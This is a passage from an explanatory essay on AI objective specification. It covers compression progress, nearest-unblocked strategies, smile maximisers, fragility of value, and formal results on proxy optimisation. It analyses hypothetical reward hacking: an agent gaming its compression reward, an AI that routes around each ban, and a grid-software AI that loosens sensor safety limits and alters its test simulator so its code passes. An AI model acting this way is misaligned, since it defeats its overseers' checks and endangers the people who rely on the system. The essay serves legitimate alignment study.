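Forgetting does produce a net gain if new data arrive before the agent relearns the law. Suppose it films another 1,000 apples first. Its record would now take a million bits without the law and 41,000 with it, so relearning gains 959,000 bits. After subtracting the earlier loss, the net gain is 480,000 bits. The ceiling still applies, because each bit arrives only once. Encryption gets the agent almost to the ceiling without any forgetting.

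If losses count as zero, there is no such ceiling. Schmidhuber leaves open how to compare the old and new code lengths, though he calls subtraction the most obvious way. In his informal version, the agent gets a reward whenever its compressor improves, and he mentions no penalty for when it gets worse. Taken literally, this would let an agent with its camera switched off earn 479,000 bits of reward each time it forgot and relearned the law of gravity. To do this, the agent would need some control over its own compressor, as a Gödel machine has. A designer can close this loophole by subtracting losses, but the problem of the encrypted stream would remain.

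### Banning the puzzle

Forbidding the agent to make puzzles for itself may not help much. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a former website for explaining technical ideas, explains why. If an agent's best option is X and the designer adds a penalty for X, the agent may next choose whatever is most like X without incurring the penalty.

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, but as it gets smarter it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine, and then a new drug not on their list. After they penalise all drugs that the AI administers by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers block each plan, and for a while the AI goes back to taking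 out the rubbish. Eventually it becomes too capable for them to edit, and it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce opiates naturally.

The same thing could happen with compression progress. If the agent is banned from building an encryption device, it could pay someone else to build one. It could also record other people's encrypted traffic and look for the keys. Or it could watch a chaotic computer simulation with a hidden starting state and then look up the state, which would be hard to distinguish from an experiment. A great many options score close to the maximum, so if the best one is banned, the next scores almost as well. A much broader ban on any data that a short key makes simple would also stop the agent from deciphering an ancient script or working out the genetic code.

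In Arbital's account, bans run into this problem only when an agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the set of options is too complicated for anyone to check completely, and the designer cannot specify exactly what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works perfectly, because anybody can see that none of the other eight squares is a disguised version of it. A ban on puzzles might also work for an agent that can only choose which of twenty telescopes to look through.

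Most of the evidence from actual cases is about people. Companies that lose a profitable tax arrangement often switch to one that barely complies with the new rule. A comment on the forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an early example from AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which generated strategies for a naval wargame, several times found a similar strategy after the rules changed. The post discusses whether an AI could learn from example bans to work out the others people would want, and the worry that it might simply learn to manipulate people.

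The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital page, largely accepts the argument but sees the example as evidence against giving an AI an explicit, directly defined goal at all. He thinks maximising something and ruling out bad solutions one at a time looks so hopeless that sensible people won't build AI that way. The page's author suspects the two of them disagree about whether advanced AI systems will end up maximising something over a large set of options anyway.

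### Whether the agent's control over its inputs is to blame

A more sympathetic reply is that valuing understanding is fine, and the trouble comes from letting the agent create the things it will understand. AI theorists discuss problems like this under the name "embedded agency", because the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict and can change that world to serve its objective.

This is a good defence of compression progress for an agent that cannot affect its inputs. Suppose an observer receives a fixed recording of the night sky. Unless it learns slowly on purpose, it can raise its total progress only by reducing the final code length, which means finding the regularities in the recording. That is fairly close to what people mean by understanding the sky.

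But Schmidhuber's theory is largely about choosing data. He says analysing incoming data is not enough, because a scientist also chooses experiments, a baby its toys and an artist the colours. He describes physicists as inventing experiments to *create* data with unknown regularities. A particle collider is also a machine for producing puzzling data, and an agent with no control over its inputs couldn't use one. Letting the agent look around without building anything would be less restrictive, but it could still find other people's encrypted data.

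The agent with the encryption device hasn't cheated, either. It has not tampered with its camera or the program that counts the bits. It has learned a true fact about a real object, and that fact explains 100 million bits of its experience. Measured by the bits it saves, this understanding is valuable, but most people would say the fact is not worth knowing, which means they care about *what* the agent understands as well as how much. Taking away the agent's control over its inputs makes worthless understanding harder to get, but such understanding still scores as high under the formula as any other that saves the same number of bits.

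Looks proposes weighting data differently, so that compressing images of human faces or the knowledge in books earns a reward and compressing a pseudorandom sequence earns none. He thinks people already work this way, and that even music and mathematics matter to us because they grow out of bodily experience. He concedes that the weighted principle is less elegant. The designer also has to choose the weights, and an agent rewarded for compressing faces could still earn reward by watching a program generate millions of artificial faces from a hidden seed, then looking up the seed.

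We could also reward only part of the compression. Finzi and colleagues divide the best description an observer can find in limited time into a program, which captures the structure in the data, and the unpredictable remainder. They call the length of the program *epiplexity*. An encrypted stream has almost no epiplexity, because nearly all of its 100 million bits are remainder. When the observer gets the key, the remainder disappears, but the program needs to grow only by roughly the length of the cipher. An agent rewarded for the growth of its program would earn about 5,000 bits for the first key and almost nothing for later ones.

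Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity as a guide to choosing training data, not as a goal for an agent, and they warn that it doesn't indicate whether the structure it measures is useful for any particular task. They also show that simple rules can generate a lot of learnable structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules, recognisable objects appear, move and collide. An agent that maximised epiplexity might spend all its time watching simulations like this, learning something new but perhaps nothing about the world outside the computer.

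## The view that almost every simple objective has a bad maximum

Yudkowsky presents the encrypted stream as an example of a general rule. People propose a simple goal for a powerful AI because the best way they can see to achieve it is to do good things. He expects the AI to find another way that achieves the goal better but does little or no good. On this view, Schmidhuber would have had the same problem if he had chosen happiness or freedom as the objective.

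Yudkowsky breaks the mistake into three steps:

1. A designer considers some options and finds that one of them, x, scores highest on the proposed objective U.
2. The designer also thinks that x is good, so V(x) is high, and concludes that it would be a great idea to build an AI that maximises U.
3. The AI searches a larger set. This contains x, but it also contains an option y that the designer never considered, and U(y) is higher than U(x) while V(y) is far lower.

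The designer may be right about every option they looked at. Yudkowsky still needs a reason to expect that some such y exists for nearly every simple U, and he finds one in the nature of human values.

### The smile maximiser

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that they were rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

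Suppose, for simplicity, that the machine maximises the number of smiles that exist at any moment. A molecular smiley might take 1,000 atoms, and the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. The other figures here are invented, and V is zero for today's world.

| Option | Does the designer consider it? | U (smiles at any moment) | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people jokes | Yes | 100 million | 1 |
| Cure diseases and end poverty | Yes | 2 billion | 100 |
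| Wire every human face into a permanent smile | No | 8 billion | −500 |
| Turn the Earth into molecular smileys | No | 10⁴⁷ | −1,000 |

The designer compares jokes with cures and correctly prefers cures on both measures. The AI considers all four options, including the smileys, which score more than 10³⁷ times higher than the cures.

Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and would "certainly not be fooled by" molecular smileys. Yudkowsky (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the rule the machine learned in training might count a smiley as a smile, even if the machine could easily tell it from a smiling person. Nobody would have trained it on that case, because it could not yet make smileys during training. It would also have no reason to check the rule against what Hibbard meant. By the time the programmers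 started frowning at the result, a vast number of smileys would outweigh their frowns.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, supports this view with a counting argument. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and every way of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles is a different possible concept. Any realistic number of labelled examples fits an enormous number of these concepts. If the examples contain only people, cats, boats and cars, then "human smiles" and "human smiles and molecular smileys" fit equally well. He illustrates the danger with a possibly untrue story about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified all the researchers' test photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so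 the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The counting argument shows that data alone cannot determine which concept a machine learns. The machine may still learn a good one, since every learning method favours some concepts over others, and people too learn what a smile is from a few examples.

Yudkowsky also objects that smiles were never what anybody wanted most, which would be a problem even if the machine learned exactly what Hibbard calls a smile. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one can remove faces, wire them into smiles and make copies. Hibbard had already revised his plan. In a 2004 paper he proposed that machines should keep relearning what human happiness is, with the agreement of the people they currently recognise as human. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine rewarded by agreement could mass-produce things that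 it counts as people agreeing.

The failure would also come late. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, Yudkowsky describes an AI that at first makes people smile, so its designers believe that experience has confirmed their method. The early results are good because the AI has few options, so they are evidence about the jokes and the cures but not about the smileys.

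### Complexity of value

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital's *Complexity of value* uses the list to argue that no short program captures what people care about, and that any goal that would lead a powerful AI to do acceptably well must have high Kolmogorov complexity.

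People often try to shorten such a list by explaining one item as a means to another. Freedom makes people happier, so perhaps happiness covers freedom. This works for an AI that can only change society slightly, because a bit more freedom may be the best way it has of making people happier. A much more powerful AI could build many brains and set each to maximum happiness, with no freedom anywhere. We can test whether one item covers another by looking for ways to get the first without the second, and Arbital claims that such ways can usually be found.

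Even a single item on the list may need a long definition. In a thought experiment on Arbital, somebody tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After a correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after a second correction, a person living in a simulation. Whoever is explaining then has to add that relationships should be real, and say what makes a real relationship a good one. Each answer supplies a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

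Arbital contrasts this with learning about the world, where a few principles apply to many problems. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and spotting enemies, and their descendants worked out general relativity, because preferring simple explanations that fit the evidence helps with all of these tasks. If values have no such common principles, an AI that handles a varied set of moral problems well may still get the next one wrong.

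Arbital also argues on mathematical grounds that we should expect complexity, because most long sequences have no short description. This is weak support, since human values are not a randomly chosen sequence, and by the same reasoning Newton should not have looked for a law of gravity. The history of attempts to reduce value to a simple principle is better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and Arbital puts Schmidhuber's compression progress in the same category. Arbital concedes that no single demonstration shows that every such proposal must fail.

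The claim is also limited to goals that directly describe what the AI should bring about. It doesn't rule out a short indirect goal such as "Find out what people would want after careful thought, and do that." It also doesn't rule out a short program that reruns evolutionary histories until it gets a species like ours, though this would take an absurd amount of computing and create and destroy billions of species.

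One commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the exact degree of complexity matters much, because nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to a precise statement of what humanity wants, even if everybody were certain that they wanted only diamonds. The reply is that complexity causes trouble even in tasks much smaller than deciding humanity's future. For example, a person who wants an AI to paint all the cars pink also wants it not to fill galaxies with pink cars, and has to convey that somehow.

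### Fragility of value

Yudkowsky thinks an AI given most of a complicated goal might still achieve none of its value, which makes the goal's complexity more worrying. If the full definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, for example, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. The missing 50 bytes might be the ones requiring that somebody is conscious to enjoy the happiness.

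Whether he is right depends on how the parts of V combine. If there are twenty parts, each scored from 0 to 1, an AI that provides nineteen in full and none of the twentieth achieves 95 per cent of the maximum when V is their average, but zero when V is their product. Consciousness seems to multiply the other parts, because a world of music and friendship with nobody conscious in it seems worthless, while adventure seems more like something that adds to the total.

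The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this claim in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Besides consciousness, Yudkowsky's examples include boredom, without which people might replay a single perfect experience forever, and contact with reality, without which they might spend their lives in simulations. Carlsmith repeats an objection from the AI researcher Katja Grace that losing one of these values is quite a specific change, and that most small changes to a person's values might do much less damage.

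The best general argument Carlsmith has found is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If a slightly wrong objective is unrelated to the true one among extreme options, then knowing that an outcome has the highest possible U gives no information about its V. We should then expect its V to be roughly that of a random arrangement of matter, which is close to zero. He does not think this argument is conclusive, because it leaves unexplained when and why the two objectives become unrelated.

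Carlsmith also points out that the argument seems to apply to people. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endless bliss in simulations, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. If any small difference in values were fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would find each other's ideal worlds worthless. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. If he is right, V must fall off more slowly in some directions than in others, and it matters which kind of error an AI's objective contains.

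### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky calls the tendency of maxima to lie at extremes "edge instantiation". He expects the true maximum of an objective other than V to look "strange, weird, and extreme" to people.

A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms and can smile once at a time. The same atoms would make 7 × 10²⁴ smileys. An AI that maximises smiles therefore loses almost 7 × 10²⁴ of them for each person it leaves alone. It gains as many smiles by converting the last person as the first, so it has no reason to stop halfway, and the plan with the most smiles contains no people. The same effect appears in linear programming, where the best solution can always be found at a corner of the permitted region.

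Diminishing returns would not necessarily save anybody. Suppose the AI scored the square root of the number of human smiles plus the square root of the number of smileys. The first human smile would add one point. But the atoms in one body would make another 7 × 10²⁴ smileys, and even on an Earth that already held about 10⁴⁷ of them, those would add about 11 points, so the best plan would still contain no people. Steeper diminishing returns can change this. With logarithms in place of square roots, the best plan would divide the atoms equally between people and smileys.

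The claim that almost every simple objective has a bad maximum is about objectives that an AI maximises over a very wide set of options, where it can rearrange things that people care about but the formula doesn't mention. Extremes aren't always bad. The shortest route between two towns is an extreme, and so is a perfectly sorted list. In chess, the simple objective of winning has a good maximum as long as the only options are legal moves.

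### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a formal version of the general claim. They study an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score on a fixed proxy. The proxy scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. They ask how much information about V the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

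Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. The first follows a policy that reflects no knowledge of either the world or V. For example, a humanoid robot running a randomly initialised neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They use the best expected result from such a policy to estimate how good things are before anyone deploys AI. The second agent knows the world well but pursues a goal that reflects no knowledge of V. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, and the expected value would be close to zero.

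A catastrophe is any expected result below a threshold t. This threshold may lie anywhere between a baseline b and the value of the harmless robot, where b is the expected result of pursuing a random goal, plus half its standard deviation. The definition is rather loose, because if t is just below the harmless robot's value, a "catastrophe" could be only slightly worse than leaving the AI switched off.

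The theorem also uses *attainability*. For a given outcome, this is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. Write a for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent achieves at least t, then

I(V; U) ≥ (1/a) × D(t ‖ b),

where I(V; U) is the mutual information between the true value and the proxy, or the number of bits that knowing U reveals about V. The last term is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability t with one that does so with probability b:

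D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

Take a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

and the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits about V. With a threshold of 0.1, it would need only about 210,000.

A simplified case in the paper shows where the multiplication comes from. All outcomes are sorted at random into a million lists, and only the outcomes on one list will turn out to be possible. The designer has to fix the proxy before anybody knows which list that is, so it has to rank a good outcome first on every list. A random choice from a list would be good 1 per cent of the time. Raising this to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits of information per list, or at least 2.33 million bits in total.

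A formula as short as Schmidhuber's falls far below this bound, since a proxy cannot contain more information about V than the designer put into it. But 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. If people supplied the information by choosing the better of two outcomes, each choice would give at most one bit, so they would need to make at least 2.33 million choices, which is a lot of work but manageable for a large company.

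### Where the much larger estimate comes from

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too demanding to meet in practice. Their main example is an AI that writes and runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the AI loosens the sensors' safety limits and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid any one trick like this after noticing it, but there are too many to list in advance.

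In this example an outcome is a complete record of everything the software will receive and log. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a million outcomes at a terabyte each would take 8 × 10¹⁸ bits. To specify that many bits, everybody on Earth would have to make one yes-or-no choice a second for about 32 years.

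This is more than three trillion times the figure of 2.33 million bits. Both calculations multiply by a million for attainability, so the whole difference comes from the other factor, which is 2.33 bits in one case and eight trillion in the other. For the KL term to reach eight trillion bits with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Cutting the baseline from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises the KL term only from 2.33 bits to about 14.

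The terabytes are the length of a full description of one outcome, but the KL term depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one possible record in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to pick a safe one from an agreed list, however long each record was. The larger estimate is right only if safe records are about as rare as one particular file among all possible files of the same size. That could be true if the possible records include every meaningless string of characters, but Marklund and colleagues give no separate argument for it, so their estimate for the grid is best read as an informal illustration.

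### Whether outcomes have independent values

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about any other. For example, a designer who knew that a day on which the lights stayed on was good would have to find out separately whether a day that differed only by one character in a log file was good too.

This is the most extreme form of complexity of value, because it makes V an enormous table of unrelated entries. If V could be fully described in 10,000 bits, no proxy could contain more than 10,000 bits of information about it, so the assumptions behind a requirement of 2.33 million bits would have to be false. The theorem gives the amount of information a proxy would need if human values were complex, but it can't show that they are.

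Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group, meaning the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in it.

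They argue that grouping would make little difference in the grid example, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, every member of a group is attainable in exactly the same environments. An agent that cannot reach one member then cannot reach any of them, so the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the requirement stays at 2.33 million bits.

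The opposite extreme gives a completely different answer. Suppose a group has a million members, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

and the requirement drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. Real cases lie somewhere between. An engineer can seldom produce one exact log file, but can usually produce *some* log of a day on which the lights stayed on. If the groups are that broad, the theorem doesn't present much of an obstacle. A low bound wouldn't prove that a safe proxy is easy to specify, only that this argument gives no reason to think it is hard.

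The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance and that the agent actually maximises it. Marklund and colleagues find that a suitably limited agent can do better than the harmless robot, even with a poor proxy. They leave open whether their result extends to trained systems that don't explicitly maximise anything after deployment.

### Learning values from data

The main reply to this view is that nobody has to write V by hand. Programmers cannot write a rule that recognises cats in photographs, but models learn to recognise them from examples. Models might learn to recognise good outcomes in the same way. The complexity of V would then be a reason to learn it from examples, but it would not make the task hopeless.

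Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes this case using GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year. He separates three things that people often confuse: an AI knowing what people value, which it might hide or lie about; people having a function they can consult that scores outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person would; and an AI acting on that function. Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to providing the function, because anybody can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a sensible answer.

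Barnett thinks this is progress on a problem that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had treated as hard in its own right. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, somebody wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the danger is that a genie will grant the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI told the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail in these ways, because they generally do what people mean. He also rejects the idea that the function has to be better than human judgement. Yudkowsky's essay was about the wisher's own judgements, all of which are already in the wisher's brain.

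Barnett's evidence also supports part of Hibbard's reply. Hibbard said that a sufficiently advanced machine would make the distinctions people find trivial, and a language model can explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. It may have learned this partly from people discussing the example, but a designer can use that kind of data.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are more optimistic still. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they argue that it will be easy to give AI systems human values. According to Pope, these values are simple enough that a system should learn them, and base its decisions on them, well before it could destroy civilisation. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of AI causing human extinction at about 1 per cent. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

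*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and that nobody ever doubted that advanced AI would know. Barnett accepts the distinction and doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. He argues that an instruction can fail because it doesn't capture what somebody meant or because the listener doesn't want to follow it, and that MIRI used to worry about both. The objection matters more to Pope and Belrose's argument, because they expect AI systems to adopt human values as well as learn them.

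Neither side objects to machines learning values. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) already recommended that AI learn human values in detail, and Hibbard's machine was also meant to learn its values.

### The maximum of a learned objective

A learned objective also has a global maximum that nobody has inspected, so Yudkowsky warns against relaxing just because the function is large, complicated and learned. People test a model's ratings on outcomes they can think of, but an AI that maximised those ratings would search for whichever outcome the model rates highest. Similarly, a teacher who marks ordinary essays well might still give full marks to a strange text that somebody found by trying billions.

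A judge can be extremely accurate and still lead a maximiser to a bad option. Suppose there are a billion options, of which 100 are excellent. A learned judge gives full marks to all 100, but also to one in a million of the rest, or about 1,000 bad options. An AI that picks at random from the options with full marks will choose a bad one ten times out of eleven. The designer would have little chance of noticing the problem beforehand, because even a check of 10,000 random options would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no mistakes.

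Barnett's standard is ordinary human judgement. A judge that meets it is good enough for assessing the plans people come up with, because those plans are few and mostly normal. It may not be good enough for choosing among a billion plans, and a human judge would have the same problem.

If there were a million excellent options instead of 100, and the same 1,000 mistakes, the AI would choose a bad option only about once in a thousand attempts. So the danger depends on how rare good outcomes are compared with the judge's mistakes, and fragility of value is the main reason to think good outcomes are very rare. GPT-4's sensible answers about everyday situations show that such mistakes are uncommon among the outcomes people ask about, but they are much weaker evidence about outcomes that only a powerful search would find.

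## The view that harm depends on what the proxy leaves out

Some theorists explain bad maxima by asking which valuable things a proxy leaves out, and whether an optimiser can use those things up to get more of what the proxy measures. If it can, maximising the proxy misallocates resources, and we can work out when this will do harm. This explanation needs no claim about how many bits it takes to describe human values.

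The main model comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. It has five parts:

- A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value, such as health or beauty.
- The true value V goes up whenever any feature goes up and the others stay the same.
- Each feature has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.
- Resources are limited. Every feature costs something, and a state is feasible only if its total cost is within the budget.
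- The proxy U counts some of the features and ignores the rest. A robot changes the world step by step until U is as high as it can go.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement.

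Suppose no feature can go below zero, and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so V is 16. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, V rises to 20, when all four features equal 5. The system continues because U can still rise, and it finishes with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two. V is then 14.1, below its starting value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, V also rises and then falls, ending below its starting value whichever pair of features the designers choose to measure.

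### Why omitted features fall to the floor

Suppose the robot has pushed U as high as it can go, but some omitted feature is still above its floor. The robot could then do the following:

1. It lowers the omitted feature slightly. U stays the same, because the proxy doesn't count this feature.
2. This frees some resources, because every feature costs something.
3. It spends them on a feature that the proxy does count, and U goes up.

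So U was not at its maximum. The robot can keep raising U by repeating these steps until every omitted feature is at its floor. The argument works for any proxy that rises with the features it counts, however valuable the omitted features are.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) had already given an informal version in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is very bad if people care about one of them. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

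Russell's "often" is needed because the proof holds only if every feature draws on the same budget. A factory owner who maximises output and ignores the workers' health will not run their health down to the minimum if sick workers produce less, because lowering this omitted feature reduces output instead of freeing resources for it. The workers lose this protection once the owner no longer needs them, so a more capable optimiser that could replace them with machines would have no reason to keep them healthy.

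The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* makes the similar point that the same proxy can be safe for one decision and harmful for another. Its example is the story of a Soviet nail factory that managers judged by the number of nails it made. That number is a good guide to how many machines to install, because an extra machine affects nothing else about the nails. Using it to choose the shape of the mould causes harm, because a smaller mould produces more nails by making each one smaller.

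### Happiness and beauty

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell grant that driving the omitted features to their floors may not even be a bad thing. It depends on what the robot buys with them. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this with a world that has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is their sum, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither x nor y below 0.

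Each extra unit of happiness costs twice as much as the last, and the same is true of beauty. The best policy is to split the budget evenly, so that 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. This gives x = y = 3.32 and V = 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0, which still uses 1 of the 20 units in the budget because 2⁰ = 1. The other 19 go to happiness, so x and V are both 4.25.

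Whether this is a loss depends on where the world starts. From (3, 3), where V is 6, maximising happiness loses 1.75. From (2, 2), where V is 4, it gains 0.25. One possible route from (3, 3) shows where the loss comes from:

| Stage | Happiness (U) | Beauty | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
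| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy works very well at first, because the starting state leaves 4 units of the budget unspent and the robot can raise happiness without reducing beauty. After that, it has to trade beauty for happiness, and each trade gains less than the one before. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness and giving up the last adds only 0.08, but the robot makes every trade because any gain in happiness raises U.

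From (2, 2), the robot can reach (4, 2) without giving up any beauty, which raises V from 4 to 6. V then falls to 4.25, losing most of that gain. Someone who compared only the start and the end would conclude that the proxy had done some good, and would miss the harm it did throughout the second half.

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that real systems usually start in a position where maximising a proxy soon does harm. Nobody objects to changes that improve one thing and make nothing else worse, so people tend to make them early. This leaves a Pareto optimum, where improving one feature means making another worse. If a factory has never adjusted its mould and happens to make giant, useless nails, shrinking the mould improves both the number and the size of the nails. A factory that has already fixed such mistakes can make more nails only by giving something up. This may still be worthwhile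 at first, for example if perfectionism has kept the number of nails too low.

In Neth's example, the Pareto optima are the states that use the whole budget of 20. Maximising happiness from any of these states ends in a loss, except at the two corners, where either happiness or beauty is already zero. But the claim that real systems start near a Pareto optimum is an observation about how organisations behave, and some institutions have left obvious improvements unmade for decades.

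### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted a general condition under which maximising any incomplete proxy does harm, and they chose compactness, a condition from topology. A set of states is *compact* if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. They require that, for every number v, the states within the budget that are worth at least v form a compact set. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually runs out of resources or pushes V below v. They apply this requirement without the floors, so features can fall any distance below zero.

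Neth's example satisfies the condition. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, because 2 to that power is 20, so a state worth at least v must have a beauty of at least v − 4.32. The same limits apply with happiness and beauty swapped, so both features are bounded in such states.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy can push V below any level, provided the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. They also prove that if the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this result does not hold. If the floor for beauty in Neth's example drops from 0 to −100, the robot lowers beauty to −100. This raises happiness only from 4.25 to 4.32, and V falls to about −95.7.

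Neth also gives an example in which the condition fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is V = x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The robot trades x for y one for one, and y is worth twice as much, so every trade increases V. With floors at zero, the robot reaches (0, 5), which is also the true optimum. If the floor of x drops to −100, it reaches (−100, 105), and V rises from 10 to 110. Leaving x out of the proxy does no harm here, even though x is valuable. This is partly luck, since if the designer had chosen x as the proxy and y had the same low floor, the robot would have reached (105, −100), where V is −95.

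The examples differ in whether trades get worse as the robot makes more of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect harm when people value each extra unit of a feature less than the last, or when each extra unit takes more resources to produce. Economists commonly make both assumptions, and both are plausible for most things people care about.

Neth makes two complaints about the compactness condition. One is that it doesn't guarantee a loss. His example satisfies the condition, but a world that starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25, because beauty cannot go below zero and the robot has to stop there. The theorem shows that maximising the proxy would be disastrous if the floors were low enough, but not that they are. In this example, a floor of −1 would turn the gain into a loss.

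The other complaint is that the condition excludes any true value that is bounded below. If V can never be less than zero, then every affordable state is worth at least zero. The set of affordable states stretches down to infinity once we ignore the floors, so it isn't compact. Yet there may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy could still do harm in such a world. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of it,

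V = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks all the states in the same order as before. Maximising happiness therefore still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

### Neth's two balance conditions

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible V has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it can never produce a state with the highest possible V.

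The happiness example passes this test, because the true optimum has 3.32 units of beauty. The proxy's optimum is worth 4.25 and the true optimum 6.64, a shortfall of 2.40 that Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. This is also the most V that anybody should be willing to give up to find out the true value and maximise that instead.

He supports the condition by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy is the deal that some of them would reach without the others. A fair deal among all of them would probably give something to at least one of those left out.

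Minimal Balance compares the result with the best possible world, which is a demanding standard. In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, including at (2, 2), where maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. *Actual Balance* compares the result with the present instead. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. When Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy must leave the world worse off than it is now.

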